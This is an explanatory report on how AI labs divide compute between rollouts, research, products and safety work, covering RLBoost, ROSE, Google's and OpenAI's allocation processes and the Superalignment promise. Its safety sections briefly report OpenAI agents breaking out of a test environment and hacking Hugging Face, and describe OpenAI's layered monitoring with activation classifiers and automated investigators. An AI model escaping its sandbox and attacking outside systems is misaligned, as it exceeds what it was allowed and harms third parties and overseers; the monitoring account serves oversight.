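A preempted training job usually has to stop as a whole, but rollouts are independent of one another and can run on scattered GPUs. RLBoost therefore runs rollouts on spot instances, which are spare machines that cloud companies rent out cheaply and can take back at any time. *RLBoost* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives average hourly prices of about $10.50 for a reserved H100 and $2.70 for a preemptible one.

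RLBoost keeps a reserved cluster for training. At the start of each step, the reserved GPUs generate rollouts for a limited time, then hand unfinished answers to the borrowed GPUs and begin training on small batches of completed ones. RLBoost lengthens this rollout period in the next step if the reserved GPUs have to wait for rollouts, and shortens it if the borrowed GPUs have to wait for training. It also limits the number of borrowed GPUs, because a step can't be shorter than its training time, however quickly the rollouts finish.

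A central program collects each answer token by token. If a GPU disappears after producing 12,000 tokens of a 14,000-token answer, another GPU reads the prompt and those 12,000 tokens together and continues from there. This is much faster than generating the tokens again, which would take five minutes at 0.025 seconds per token. When a new GPU becomes available, it copies the latest weights from the reserved cluster and can join in the middle of a step.

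The RLBoost paper tested its system with real records of when spot instances were available. The baseline used only the reserved GPUs for both rollouts and training.

| Model size | Reserved GPUs | Throughput compared with the baseline | Extra training for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 8 | 1.66 times | 34% |
| 14 billion parameters | 8 | 1.97 times | 49% |
| 32 billion parameters | 16 | 1.51 times | 28% |

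RLBoost's gains depend on how many spare GPUs are available. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the gain in training per dollar fell to 37 per cent in a period with frequent preemptions. If no GPUs are spare, RLBoost does all the rollouts on the reserved cluster. The tests were small, and if a lab ran hundreds of such jobs at once, they might compete for the same spare chips.

### ROSE: rollouts beside customers' requests

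A lab's own serving cluster is another source of spare capacity. *ROSE* keeps a rollout model and a serving model on the same GPU, so neither has to be reloaded when demand changes. Customers' requests have priority, so when they surge, ROSE quickly takes memory back from the rollouts and delays their computation. A rollout can wait a few seconds without much harm, especially if longer ones are still running.

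The serving cluster may be in a different data centre from the training cluster, which makes sending new weights slow. ROSE sends only the weights that have changed. More than 95 per cent of the weights stay the same from one step to the next, so a transfer takes less than 20 seconds even over a fairly slow connection.

Gao and colleagues tested ROSE with 16 to 48 training GPUs and 16 to 64 serving GPUs. It trained models 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast as systems with a fixed set of GPUs. Some of this gain probably comes from having more GPUs. Compared with systems that also borrow GPUs, including RLBoost, ROSE reduced rollout time by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5. Serving met its response-time targets in all the tests.

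ROSE could let a lab use the same GPUs to serve customers and do research. But it depends on the serving GPUs having spare capacity, so it would provide the least extra computing when customer demand is highest.

### What outdated rollouts do to learning

Asynchronous training overlaps rollouts with weight updates, which reduces idle time without needing other jobs or extra GPUs. However, the model then learns partly from attempts by its older versions. Suppose an older version guessed the answer in half of its attempts, and the current version guesses in only a tenth. The old rollouts make guessing look five times as common as it is now, so much of each update corrects a habit that the model has mostly lost. Training software can compensate by counting each old guess as a fifth of an attempt. This reduces the amount of useful data in each batch, and the correction becomes less reliable as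 the versions grow further apart.

AReaL is the best-known fully asynchronous system. According to *RollPacker* (2025), its updates may use rollouts from many steps earlier, and methods of this kind often make models less accurate and training less stable. Wu, Cao and colleagues make the same criticism and write that companies have settled on synchronous training for this reason. Both groups were presenting their own synchronous systems, so they had an interest in stressing the problem.

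Alibaba and other companies use asynchronous training. *RollArt* describes a system that overlaps rollouts with training but limits how outdated the rollouts may be. Alibaba used it on more than 3,000 GPUs to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters for its coding product Qoder. *PlexRL* allows rollouts to be one step out of date. With a limit this strict, the model changes little between rollout and update, so the harm is likely to be much smaller than with rollouts from many steps earlier.

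Asynchronous training, like a change in batch size, can distort a comparison between two training runs. If one run gets fewer training GPUs, its updates will be less frequent, so its rollouts will be fewer steps out of date. A team can at least record how many steps out of date the rollouts were in each run.

### Anthropic's usage limits

By spring 2026, customers were competing with research for chips at Anthropic. Axios' *AI's compute wars*, from April, reports that Anthropic limited usage during peak hours and that paying customers faced outages because capacity had not kept up with demand. OpenAI responded by saying it would double its own limits. A source told Axios that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs.

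The effect on training depends on whether the job can change size. A job that gives up a quarter of its chips for eight hours a day loses about 8 per cent of its GPU-hours. A job that can't shrink has to stop for those eight hours, so it loses 33 per cent.

Buying more chips doesn't solve the problem quickly, because labs often have to commit to capacity before they know how much customers will want. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much, and has indicated that temporarily losing some customers would be better.

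Usage limits show that a lab is short of serving capacity, but they don't show how much compute it has taken from research. Anthropic might have needed limits because it reserved chips for research, or because it had already moved every suitable chip to serving. The report about training schedules suggests that research gave way to serving at peak hours, but it rests on one unnamed source and doesn't specify which jobs were affected.

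## Google and OpenAI: how people decide which projects get compute

Anthropic had to weigh customers' needs against research when chips ran short in spring 2026. Google and OpenAI face the same choice, and more people there have described how they make it.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, gets its computing from its parent company, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so it competes with Google's search and cloud businesses for compute before its researchers compete with one another. OpenAI rents nearly all its chips from cloud companies and decides for itself how to divide them between research and products.

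### Google Brain's market for chips

Until 2023, Google had two large AI labs, DeepMind in London and Google Brain in California. Brain let researchers pursue their own ideas with little supervision. Each researcher received credits to spend on chips in an internal system where prices rose and fell with demand, former researchers Andrew Dai and Anna Goldie recall in *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*, a May 2026 Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times. Some researchers pooled their credits and used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday, which Goldie remembers as a powerful way for a group to get something done.

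Google has not published its pricing formula, but a simplified example shows how such a market behaves. Suppose 20 researchers share 2,000 chips, each gets 100 credits per day, and the price of a chip is the total credits bid divided by the number of chips. If everyone bids everything, a chip costs one credit and each researcher gets 100 chips. If ten researchers are on holiday and bid nothing, the price halves and the other ten get 200 chips each. If the absent ten instead lend their credits to one working colleague, the price stays at one credit, and that colleague gets 1,100 chips while the other nine get 100 each.

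The price leads researchers to move flexible work to quiet days without a manager stepping in. But if everyone has the same number of credits, how large a project can be depends on how many colleagues support it. In the example, a researcher who needs all 2,000 chips has to persuade the other 19 to stop work.

David Luan led engineering at OpenAI before co-leading Google Brain. In Latent Space's March 2024 interview *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, Luan says that under what he calls the Brain Credit Marketplace, anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to convince 19 or 20 colleagues not to run theirs. Google had more compute than OpenAI, and its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. One of those researchers, Noam Shazeer, already wanted to build a model with a trillion parameters. Luan thinks Google would have beaten OpenAI if it had given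 Shazeer half of its TPUs.

Luan was on the winning side of that race, and crediting OpenAI's willingness to concentrate its computing flatters that side. But Jeff Dean, a senior leader at Google throughout, told Latent Space in February 2026 that he would "somewhat agree". He added that Brain, other parts of Google Research and DeepMind were all building their own language or multimodal models (which handle images as well as text), dividing the company's best people as well as its chips. Dean wrote a one-page memo calling the arrangement stupid and proposing a single model, which became Gemini. Since much of the division was between organisations, abolishing Brain's credits would not have ended it.

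### After the merger: priority for Gemini

Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind in 2023, and DeepMind had always been more top-down than Brain. Current and former employees now say compute goes mostly to high-priority projects, above all Gemini. Tom McGrath, a researcher who left in 2023, told the Los Angeles Times that people at the top labs join the big training run partly because it brings compute and promotions, and partly because they may otherwise get no accelerators.

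Google still has a pool of compute for individual researchers, but Dai says it is constrained whenever the company is training large models. If the pool is whatever the main projects leave over, a small increase in their share can shrink it a lot. For example, if the main projects go from 90 to 95 per cent of the chips, they have less than 6 per cent more chips than before, but individual researchers have half as many.

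According to Dai, Google paused some research projects for about three months in 2024 because of a large training run, and some people gave up their work as a result. No other named person has confirmed this, and it is unclear how many projects stopped. A pause that long does more harm than the loss of GPU-hours alone, because researchers who can't run experiments for three months usually move on to something else.

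Dai also says researchers who want more compute now tend to choose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next Gemini, because leaders find those easier to approve. The problem he wanted to work on fit that pattern less well. In summer 2025 he photographed a board game in progress and asked Gemini who was winning, and neither Gemini nor rival models could tell. He concluded that he would never get enough compute at Google to work on the problem, and left to found the company Elorian.

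Google replied that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for giving computing to its most important priorities, and that this process balances current customers against long-term research. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that leaders make sure DeepMind has what it needs to build the best models. Computing is in short supply at Google. Google Cloud's backlog of contracted work nearly doubled in one quarter to more than $460 billion, and a Google Cloud executive says in a16z's *Surviving the AI Sprint* that even the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs are fully used. Google's reply contains no figures, so it neither confirms nor refutes Dai's claims about individual researchers.

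### Shazeer, Brin and Hassabis

Seniority doesn't guarantee a stable allocation either. Shazeer left Google in 2021. In 2024 the company paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought him back, and he became a co-lead of Gemini. Less than two years later, he wrote to one of his teams that Google had cut the team's computing in favour of another project, according to *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times in October 2026. The reporters do not explain how they know about the note or name the project that benefited.

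Shazeer left for OpenAI shortly afterwards, in June 2026. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. In the public remarks quoted in Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* and Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator*, both sides offered the usual courtesies and did not mention chips.

The Wall Street Journal report cites only unnamed people for two further claims. One is that Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, sometimes overrides the formal process and moves computing to projects he considers important. The other is that Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind until he became its chairman in August 2026, has expressed frustration at how little computing goes to long-term research. If Hassabis could not change this while he ran the lab, someone above him was making the decision, which would fit with the parent company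 controlling DeepMind's supply.

Google also uses computing to keep people. Goldie says the company offered her more of it when she was about to leave and start Ricursive Intelligence. She left anyway, and says the new company now has about as much computing as Google had offered, so the amount can't have been the main attraction. Goldie stresses that she no longer needs permission from about ten layers of management, and Dai stresses that a start-up that pays for a year of computing will get it. Founders have reason to speak well of their decision, though, and start-ups can also lose their supply. The chief executive of Arcee, a start-up, told the Wall Street Journal that a computing deal had collapsed when the supplier's data centre was delayed.

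Ioannis Antonoglou's experience supports both sides. He had plenty of compute for AlphaGo, the Go program DeepMind's leaders had chosen to back. Later, on Gemini, he thought Google was giving too little compute to post-training, the stage after pretraining. He and a colleague believed reinforcement learning would be the next big advance, and they left in 2024 to found Reflection AI. Reinforcement learning has since become a major use of accelerators, so in this case the people who left were better forecasters than Google. Others must have left over ideas that failed, and reporters are less likely to interview them.

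### Who decides at OpenAI

Brockman's often-quoted remark about "pain and suffering" comes from an October 2025 interview with the YouTube presenter Matthew Berman. In the interview, Brockman said that OpenAI's senior leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman and head of applications Fidji Simo, set the overall split between research and products. The chief scientist and the head of research then divide the research portion, and a small operations team finds the GPUs, mostly by taking them from projects that are winding down.

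*Greg Brockman*, a list of his media appearances, includes a 2026 *TIME* interview about a leadership shake-up at OpenAI and his expanding role, so other people may now decide how the company splits compute between research and products.

How OpenAI divides compute among research projects is better documented. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, described the process in the Core Memory podcast episode *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). Every one to two months, he and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one, and rank them. OpenAI has about 500 research staff, and Chen regards the allocation as a message to them about what matters. He says the hardest part is telling a team that OpenAI can't fund its project for now.

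Spending ten minutes on each of 300 projects would take 50 hours, so the two leaders probably rely heavily on what managers tell them about all but the largest projects, and a team that presents its work well has an advantage. Chen says people are "very creative" in the backroom deals they try to make for GPUs.

By June 2026, OpenAI had begun to direct compute more firmly from the top, Chen says in *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* (2026). Each research organisation, such as pretraining or reinforcement learning, contributes perhaps three to five big bets to the main plan, and these get large blocks of compute. Managers also receive flexible pools of compute, which they can use for whatever they believe in or to adjust the allocations Chen has set.

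If reviews happen every one to two months, an idea that comes up at a random time waits an average of two to four weeks for the next one. A manager with a flexible pool can provide compute for a first experiment the same day, and the researcher can then bring evidence to the review. Chen says several core parts of OpenAI's plan began this way, with a researcher who had results but no backing from leadership.

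OpenAI also uses credits, but researchers have to apply to top executives for them before a project can begin, according to *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a February 2026 Financial Times report published in The Irish Times. Researchers at Brain already held their credits and decided for themselves how to use them.

### Complaints from teams outside language models

The same report relies on ten current and former employees, most of them unnamed, for its main claim that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Several unnamed people said OpenAI often refused requests from researchers working on anything else, or gave them too little compute to test their ideas. Others said the teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected.

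An allocation that is too small to test an idea can be worse than none. Suppose an experiment needs 10,000 GPU-hours to give a clear result, and ten teams get 5,000 each. The lab uses 50,000 GPU-hours and learns very little. If it gave five of the teams 10,000 each and the rest nothing, it would get five clear results from the same number of GPU-hours.

The report also describes a dispute over one researcher's project. Jerry Tworek, who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, wanted to study continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without forgetting what it knew. Unnamed people close to Tworek said that leaders turned down his requests for more compute and staff, and that this led to a stand-off with Pachocki, who thought the existing approach to language models was more promising. Tworek left in January 2026. In his public statement, he said only that he wanted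 to explore research that is hard to do at OpenAI.

Pachocki, who disagreed with Tworek's approach, was also one of the two people who ranked the projects. He may well have been right about the science, but a researcher in Tworek's position can only ask the chief executive or another company for compute.

Chen rejected the report's description. He said that long-term, foundational research was still central to OpenAI and accounted for most of its computing and investment, with hundreds of bottom-up projects.

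Two months later, in an interview with Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman confirmed part of what the unnamed employees had said. OpenAI had shut down video generation, though Sora's research would continue for robotics. Brockman said that Sora was built on a different branch of technology from the GPT models, and that pursuing both was very hard with limited compute. Image generation kept its support because OpenAI had rebuilt it on the GPT design, so it benefited from the same work as everything else. A project's chances of getting compute at OpenAI therefore depend partly on how much technology it shares with the main models.

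Brockman said OpenAI's two highest priorities were a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems, and that it would not have enough computing even for those. Asked whether the company might miss something by concentrating on one kind of model, he answered, "absolutely, yes". He also said that allocating computing was becoming more painful over time. This was despite OpenAI's computing capacity growing about 4.5-fold during 2025, from the equivalent of 384,000 H100 GPUs to 1.74 million, according to Epoch AI's estimates.

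Chen's answer and the complaints can both be true. "Foundational research" can include years of work on how language models learn, so the category could receive most of the chips while a team studying something else gets almost nothing. Outsiders can't check Chen's claim without knowing which projects OpenAI counts as foundational, and OpenAI hasn't published a list.

### How much goes to the final training run

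The nearest thing to outside evidence is an estimate of how much R&D compute spending goes to final training runs, the ones that produce a released model. Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Most of this spending went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models they never released.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Period | Estimated share for final training runs |
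|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | October 2024 to September 2025 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | July 2024 to June 2025 | 12.3% |

The OpenAI figures come from an earlier estimate by Epoch AI, the research group where Denain and Wu published theirs. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. To estimate what their final runs cost, Denain and Wu started from the number of calculations each model needed:

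cost = calculations ÷ (peak calculations per GPU-hour × utilisation) × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation here is the fraction of the chip's peak speed that training achieves. The researchers matched each company's spending to models released about a quarter later, because a company pays for most of a model's development before releasing it.

A model that needed 3 × 10²⁴ calculations would take 3.4 million GPU-hours to train on H800 GPUs, which can each do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ per second, at 25 per cent utilisation. At $2 per GPU-hour, training would cost $6.7 million. Denain and Wu mostly assume a utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3, which would put the cost between $3.6 million and $16.9 million. They used 50,000 random draws to reflect this uncertainty in their results.

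Denain and Wu put utilisation during reinforcement learning at 5 to 20 per cent in their main text but at 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix. Using the appendix's range would make the estimated cost of that stage two to five times as high.

The gap between MiniMax and the others depends largely on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share MiniMax spent on final runs falls to 12.2 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 6.4 to 23.5. This underestimates the share for the remaining models, because it excludes Hailuo's final runs but still counts its experiments. Z.ai's share is probably a little too high, because the company disclosed only what it paid outside suppliers, not the cost of its own machines. Companies that follow the leaders should need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share on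 final runs, but three uncertain figures aren't enough to show whether they do.

The broad result, that final runs account for less than half of R&D spending, is more robust than any of the percentages. OpenAI's final runs would have to have cost five times the estimate to reach half. Chen also said in 2025 that exploration gets more compute than training the finished model. But the estimates measure money, and experiments usually use their chips less efficiently than a final run does, so the final run probably accounts for a larger share of the calculations than of the spending.

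A training run that uses a small share of a year's computing can displace a lot of other work while it lasts. If a lab has a constant number of chips and its final run uses 10 per cent of the year's computing within three months, the run occupies 40 per cent of the chips during that time. This may explain how a single run at Google could stop other projects for a quarter.

Spending figures for 2024 allow a rough check on Chen's claim that foundational research gets more than half of OpenAI's compute. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's reported cloud compute spending that year at $6.8 billion, of which about $4.5 billion went to R&D other than final training runs. Foundational research would have needed at least $3.4 billion, or about three-quarters of that R&D spending. That is possible if OpenAI counts most of its experiments on language models as foundational, but hard to believe otherwise. Chen was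 speaking in 2026, when the proportions may have been different.

### Markets, ranking and quotas

Google Brain used a market in compute credits, and OpenAI's leaders rank projects in reviews. A lab can also give each team a fixed quota of accelerators without intervening further. The table compares how the three methods are likely to perform in a lab that is short of chips.

| | Market | Ranking by leaders | Fixed quotas |
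|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Small jobs can start at once at the current price; a giant job needs many supporters | Leaders can move thousands of chips in a day, but a new idea may wait weeks for a review | Immediate within the quota, slow to change |
| Information about value | Good on urgency, weaker on importance | Leaders can compare whole programmes, but mostly hear pitches | Only what leaders knew when they set the quotas |
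| Protection of long-term work | Lasts as long as the researcher has credits and prices stay affordable | Weak, unless leaders rank the work highly | Strong, if nobody can take the chips back |
| Exposure to power struggles | Mainly over who gets how many credits | High at every review | High when leaders set the quotas, low in between |

The best argument for a market is that researchers know things their leaders don't, such as whether an experiment can wait until the weekend or whether a smaller one would answer the same question. Researchers give up nothing by pitching to an executive, so everyone has a reason to describe their project as urgent. A bid is more believable because it uses up credits the researcher could have spent on something else. A researcher with credits can also test an idea that no executive likes, and the transformer came out of Google's loosely supervised research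 culture.

Prices don't solve the problem Luan described. In an ordinary market, somebody with a very valuable project can borrow money and repay it from the profits. A researcher at Brain could borrow colleagues' credits but had no profits to repay them with, so pooling credits depended on goodwill. A lab could avoid relying on goodwill by giving leaders a large stock of credits for a few big projects, but the leaders would then be ranking projects again, and their bids would raise the price for everyone else.

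Leaders who rank projects can commit a large part of the lab to one idea, which Brain's researchers couldn't do. Some results are out of reach when 20 people each have 5 per cent of the chips. OpenAI's reasoning models are a good example, because many of its staff doubted them. Chen recalls colleagues asking why the company should try something new when its existing methods worked. He says it took conviction from Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, and a lot of steering to persuade the company. A market in which those doubters held most of the credits might never have given the work large amounts of compute.

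This evidence comes mostly from people who, like Luan and Chen, describe concentrated bets that succeeded. A lab that concentrated its compute on a bad idea would have less to say about it in interviews. Rankings also depend on who makes them. If the unnamed sources are right about Brin, a project's position at Google can change because one powerful person takes an interest in it. His interventions aren't necessarily mistakes, since they can rescue a good project that the formal process has missed, but researchers can't plan around them.

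Fixed quotas suit work that takes longer than the interval between reviews. Suppose a project needs a year to produce results and has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each review. With a review every two months, its chance of lasting the year is 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent. With monthly reviews, it is 28 per cent. Even if leaders made a sensible decision at every review, few long projects could finish. People who expect this will propose short projects, which Dai says happens at Google.

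The usual objection to quotas is that they waste compute, as on SenseTime's Helios clusters, but schedulers can avoid much of this waste by lending out unused quota. However, schedulers can't judge how valuable a project is. A team whose project is no longer useful keeps its chips until leaders revise the quotas, and formal fairness rules like those in Themis or Gavel would not reveal the problem either.

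OpenAI ranks its main projects and also gives managers flexible pools of compute, while Google ranks projects and keeps a pool for individuals. For long-term work, the most useful addition looks like a modest quota that the scheduler lends to other jobs when the quota is idle. This would take little compute from the main projects, and researchers wouldn't have to justify the quota again every month.

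But the quota has to hold when leaders most want the chips. Google's pool for individuals shrinks while large models are training, which is when researchers most need its protection. A lab could check its own pools by comparing the GPU-hours they provided in the months before and after a large run began. In 2023, OpenAI made a much more explicit promise of compute to a team working on safety.

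## OpenAI's Superalignment team: the promised 20 per cent and what safety work receives

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who ran the company's work on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

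The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast amounts of compute to run it at scale. The team would therefore have needed the most accelerators late in the four years. OpenAI dissolved it, by then about 25 people, after less than eleven months.

### Refused requests

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), published in Fortune, draws on interviews with half a dozen people familiar with the team. All of them said the team never got close to a fifth of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its share of the company's regular compute budget, which leaders reassessed every quarter, was far smaller. Between reviews, researchers could request "flex" compute beyond their budget, but leaders routinely refused the team's requests. According to the same people, Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told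 the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote publicly that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources backed this up. They said the shortage had worsened after November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman with Sutskever's support and then had to take him back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

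Altman and Brockman replied publicly to Leike, thanking him and calling for safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. The parts of the reply that Kahn quotes don't address how much compute the team had received.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or shares in the company. Leike confirmed the shortage under his own name but gave no figure. In April 2026, Tech Brew cited a New Yorker report that the team got only about 1 to 2 per cent of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware. If an old chip does a third of the work of a new one, 2 per cent of the GPU-hours is only about 0.7 per cent of the computing.

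OpenAI had to keep its four-year promise through 16 quarterly budgets. One of Kahn's sources said that the company never set clear metrics for calculating the 20 per cent. Without them, administrators had no number to enter as a quota, and the team had to keep asking for compute.

### What the 20 per cent could have meant

According to Kahn's source, nobody told the team whether to expect 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year, or perhaps 1 or 2 per cent a year for the first three years and most of the rest in the fourth. The public wording was also unclear. In the announcement's subtitle, OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the problem but set no period for using the compute. The South China Morning Post wrote of a fifth of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include chips that had not yet arrived.

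OpenAI's reported computing capacity was 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. The table uses these figures to compare four readings of the 20 per cent promise. The third assumes 1 per cent in each of the first three years and 17 per cent in the fourth.

| Reading | Capacity for the effort | Share of 2023 capacity | Share of 2025 capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the 2023 capacity in every year | 0.04 GW | 20% | 2.1% |
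| A fifth in total, spread evenly | 0.01 GW | 5% | 0.5% |
| A fifth in total, mostly in the fourth year | 0.002 GW, then 0.034 GW | 1%, then 17% | 0.1%, then 1.8% |
| A fifth of whatever OpenAI has at the time | 0.04 GW in 2023, 0.38 GW in 2025 | 20% | 20% |

In 2025, the most generous reading of the promise would have provided 190 times as much compute as the least generous. The words "secured to date" point to one of the first three readings, so even if OpenAI had kept its promise in full, the effort might have had only 0.1 to 2.1 per cent of the company's capacity two years later.

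Power capacity is only a proxy for compute secured. Newer chips do more calculations per gigawatt than older ones, so the fixed amount promised probably shrank even faster as a share of OpenAI's computing. But "secured" may have included chips under contract that OpenAI had not yet received in 2023, which would make the promised amount larger.

If the New Yorker's figure is right, the team's compute fell short of every reading except the third. That reading can't be tested against the team's first year, because most of the compute would have come in the fourth year, which ends in July 2027. OpenAI had also promised the compute for superintelligence alignment and expected many teams to contribute. Goldman and Kahn (2024) cite a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research. Once that happened, outsiders could no longer track the promised compute through the team.

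### Safety compute at three labs in 2026

In September 2026, Mark Chen told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI had shifted between 5 and 10 per cent of its computing resources from training toward safety work, including monitoring, according to a summary of the interview in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Two months earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. In August, Altman said that "a lot of compute" had gone to monitoring systems as well as alignment research, in a remark quoted by the blogger thezvi.

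Five per cent of OpenAI's 2025 capacity would be 0.095 gigawatts, more than twice a fifth of its 2023 capacity. OpenAI could therefore now be using more compute for safety than it promised in 2023, even on the first reading. But the two amounts cover different work. The 2023 announcement described Superalignment as an addition to work on the safety of current models, whereas much of the monitoring in 2026 protects against the models OpenAI is training and using now.

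Chen's figure also describes a change, so safety's resulting share depends on where OpenAI started. A starting share of 1 per cent would rise to between 6 and 11 per cent, and one of 10 per cent would rise to between 15 and 20. If he meant a share of training compute, and training uses 60 per cent of OpenAI's total, the change would be only 3 to 6 per cent of the total.

Anthropic's most specific figures are about staff. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company first moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. It is now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. On overall spending, Amodei (2026) claims only in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying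 and addressing AI risks and informing the public about them.

A team's compute can't be calculated from its headcount. A hundred people with a quota of eight accelerators each have 800 between them, but they may need almost none if their work is strengthening passwords and replacing vulnerable software. Staff and compute can even move in opposite directions. In autumn 2026, while OpenAI was putting more compute into safety, it dismissed three employees who worked on safety and alignment. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information. They dispute this and say the company punished them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers.

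Google DeepMind draws its computing from Google, so any figure for its safety share would depend on whether the total was DeepMind's accelerators or all of Google's. If DeepMind used a quarter of Google's accelerators, and used 4 per cent of that quarter for safety, the share would be 1 per cent of Google's total.

### The cost of monitoring

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's new monitoring, which has several stages. Small detectors called activation classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use progressively more compute to examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who should pause the activity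 unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

OpenAI requires monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, if the model is at least as capable as one called Sol. For its stronger model Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference being monitored, though this varies a great deal between workloads.

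The percentage applies to inference, so monitoring adds a smaller percentage to a whole job. If a reinforcement learning job uses 800 accelerators for rollouts and 200 for updating the model, monitoring the rollouts takes another 160, which makes the job 16 per cent larger. Pretraining involves no rollouts, so it needs no extra compute for this kind of monitoring.

Monitoring could account for a large part of the shift that Chen described. If monitored inference amounts to a quarter of OpenAI's compute, monitoring would take 5 per cent of the total, which equals the lower figure and would leave nothing for new alignment research. OpenAI has not published the split.

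The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company is absorbing the cost instead of charging customers. Monitoring therefore competes with research for the same budget.

### How the definition changes the share

A hypothetical lab uses 35 per cent of its compute to serve customers, 25 per cent for pretraining and general experiments, 25 per cent for reinforcement learning (20 for rollouts and 5 for updates) and 5 per cent for agents that help its staff. The remaining 10 per cent could all count as safety work. Half of that is used to monitor the rollouts and the staff's agents, which takes 20 per cent as much compute as running them.

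| What counts as safety | Share of all compute | Share of compute excluding customer service |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability research | 1% | 1.5% |
| The same, plus safety tests before release | 2% | 3.1% |
| The same, plus alignment training | 5% | 7.7% |
| The same, plus monitoring | 10% | 15.4% |

The lab could truthfully report a safety share of 1 per cent or 15 per cent. If it then doubled its rollouts, it would need 20 more units of compute for the rollouts and 4 more for monitoring, raising its total from 100 to 124. Under the broadest definition, safety's share of all compute would rise from 10 to 11.3 per cent, although the lab had expanded only its ordinary training and the checks on it. The share for alignment and interpretability research would fall to 0.8 per cent.

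Alignment training is the hardest safety work to separate from other training. OpenAI now applies its alignment methods at more stages of reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding models for being honest about their actions and limitations. If a tenth of the tasks in a run test honesty, a lab might count a tenth of the run as safety work, or it might count the whole run because every task has a reward designed to discourage cheating. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had "moved safety work deeper into the model lifecycle". This may well make models safer, but it also leaves fewer jobs that can be clearly classified as safety work or not.

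A useful figure would at least separate research from monitoring. Research compute shows how much a lab is investing in finding new methods, while monitoring compute depends mainly on how much the lab's models run and how closely it watches them.

### What safety experiments need from a cluster

Alignment experiments often consist of many medium-sized jobs. In December 2023, the Superalignment team published a study in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligent system. Such an experiment might use seven model sizes, which form 21 weaker-stronger pairs. Training each pair three times to check consistency takes 63 runs, plus more for comparison. The runs are independent, so a scheduler can fit them into gaps, and it can preempt them if they save checkpoints. But the runs with the largest models, which are closest to the problem the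 team wanted to solve, use the most compute.

The team also planned to train misaligned models to test whether its methods could detect them. To do that, researchers need both permission to change a model's weights and enough chips to train it.

Interpretability researchers record a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. The customer interface returns only text, so they can't use it for this and may need many chips even for a short experiment. A model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, which would fill 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The model also needs some memory to run, which brings the total to four eight-GPU nodes. A researcher who wants to look at a single prompt for ten minutes therefore has to wait until 32 GPUs can start together.

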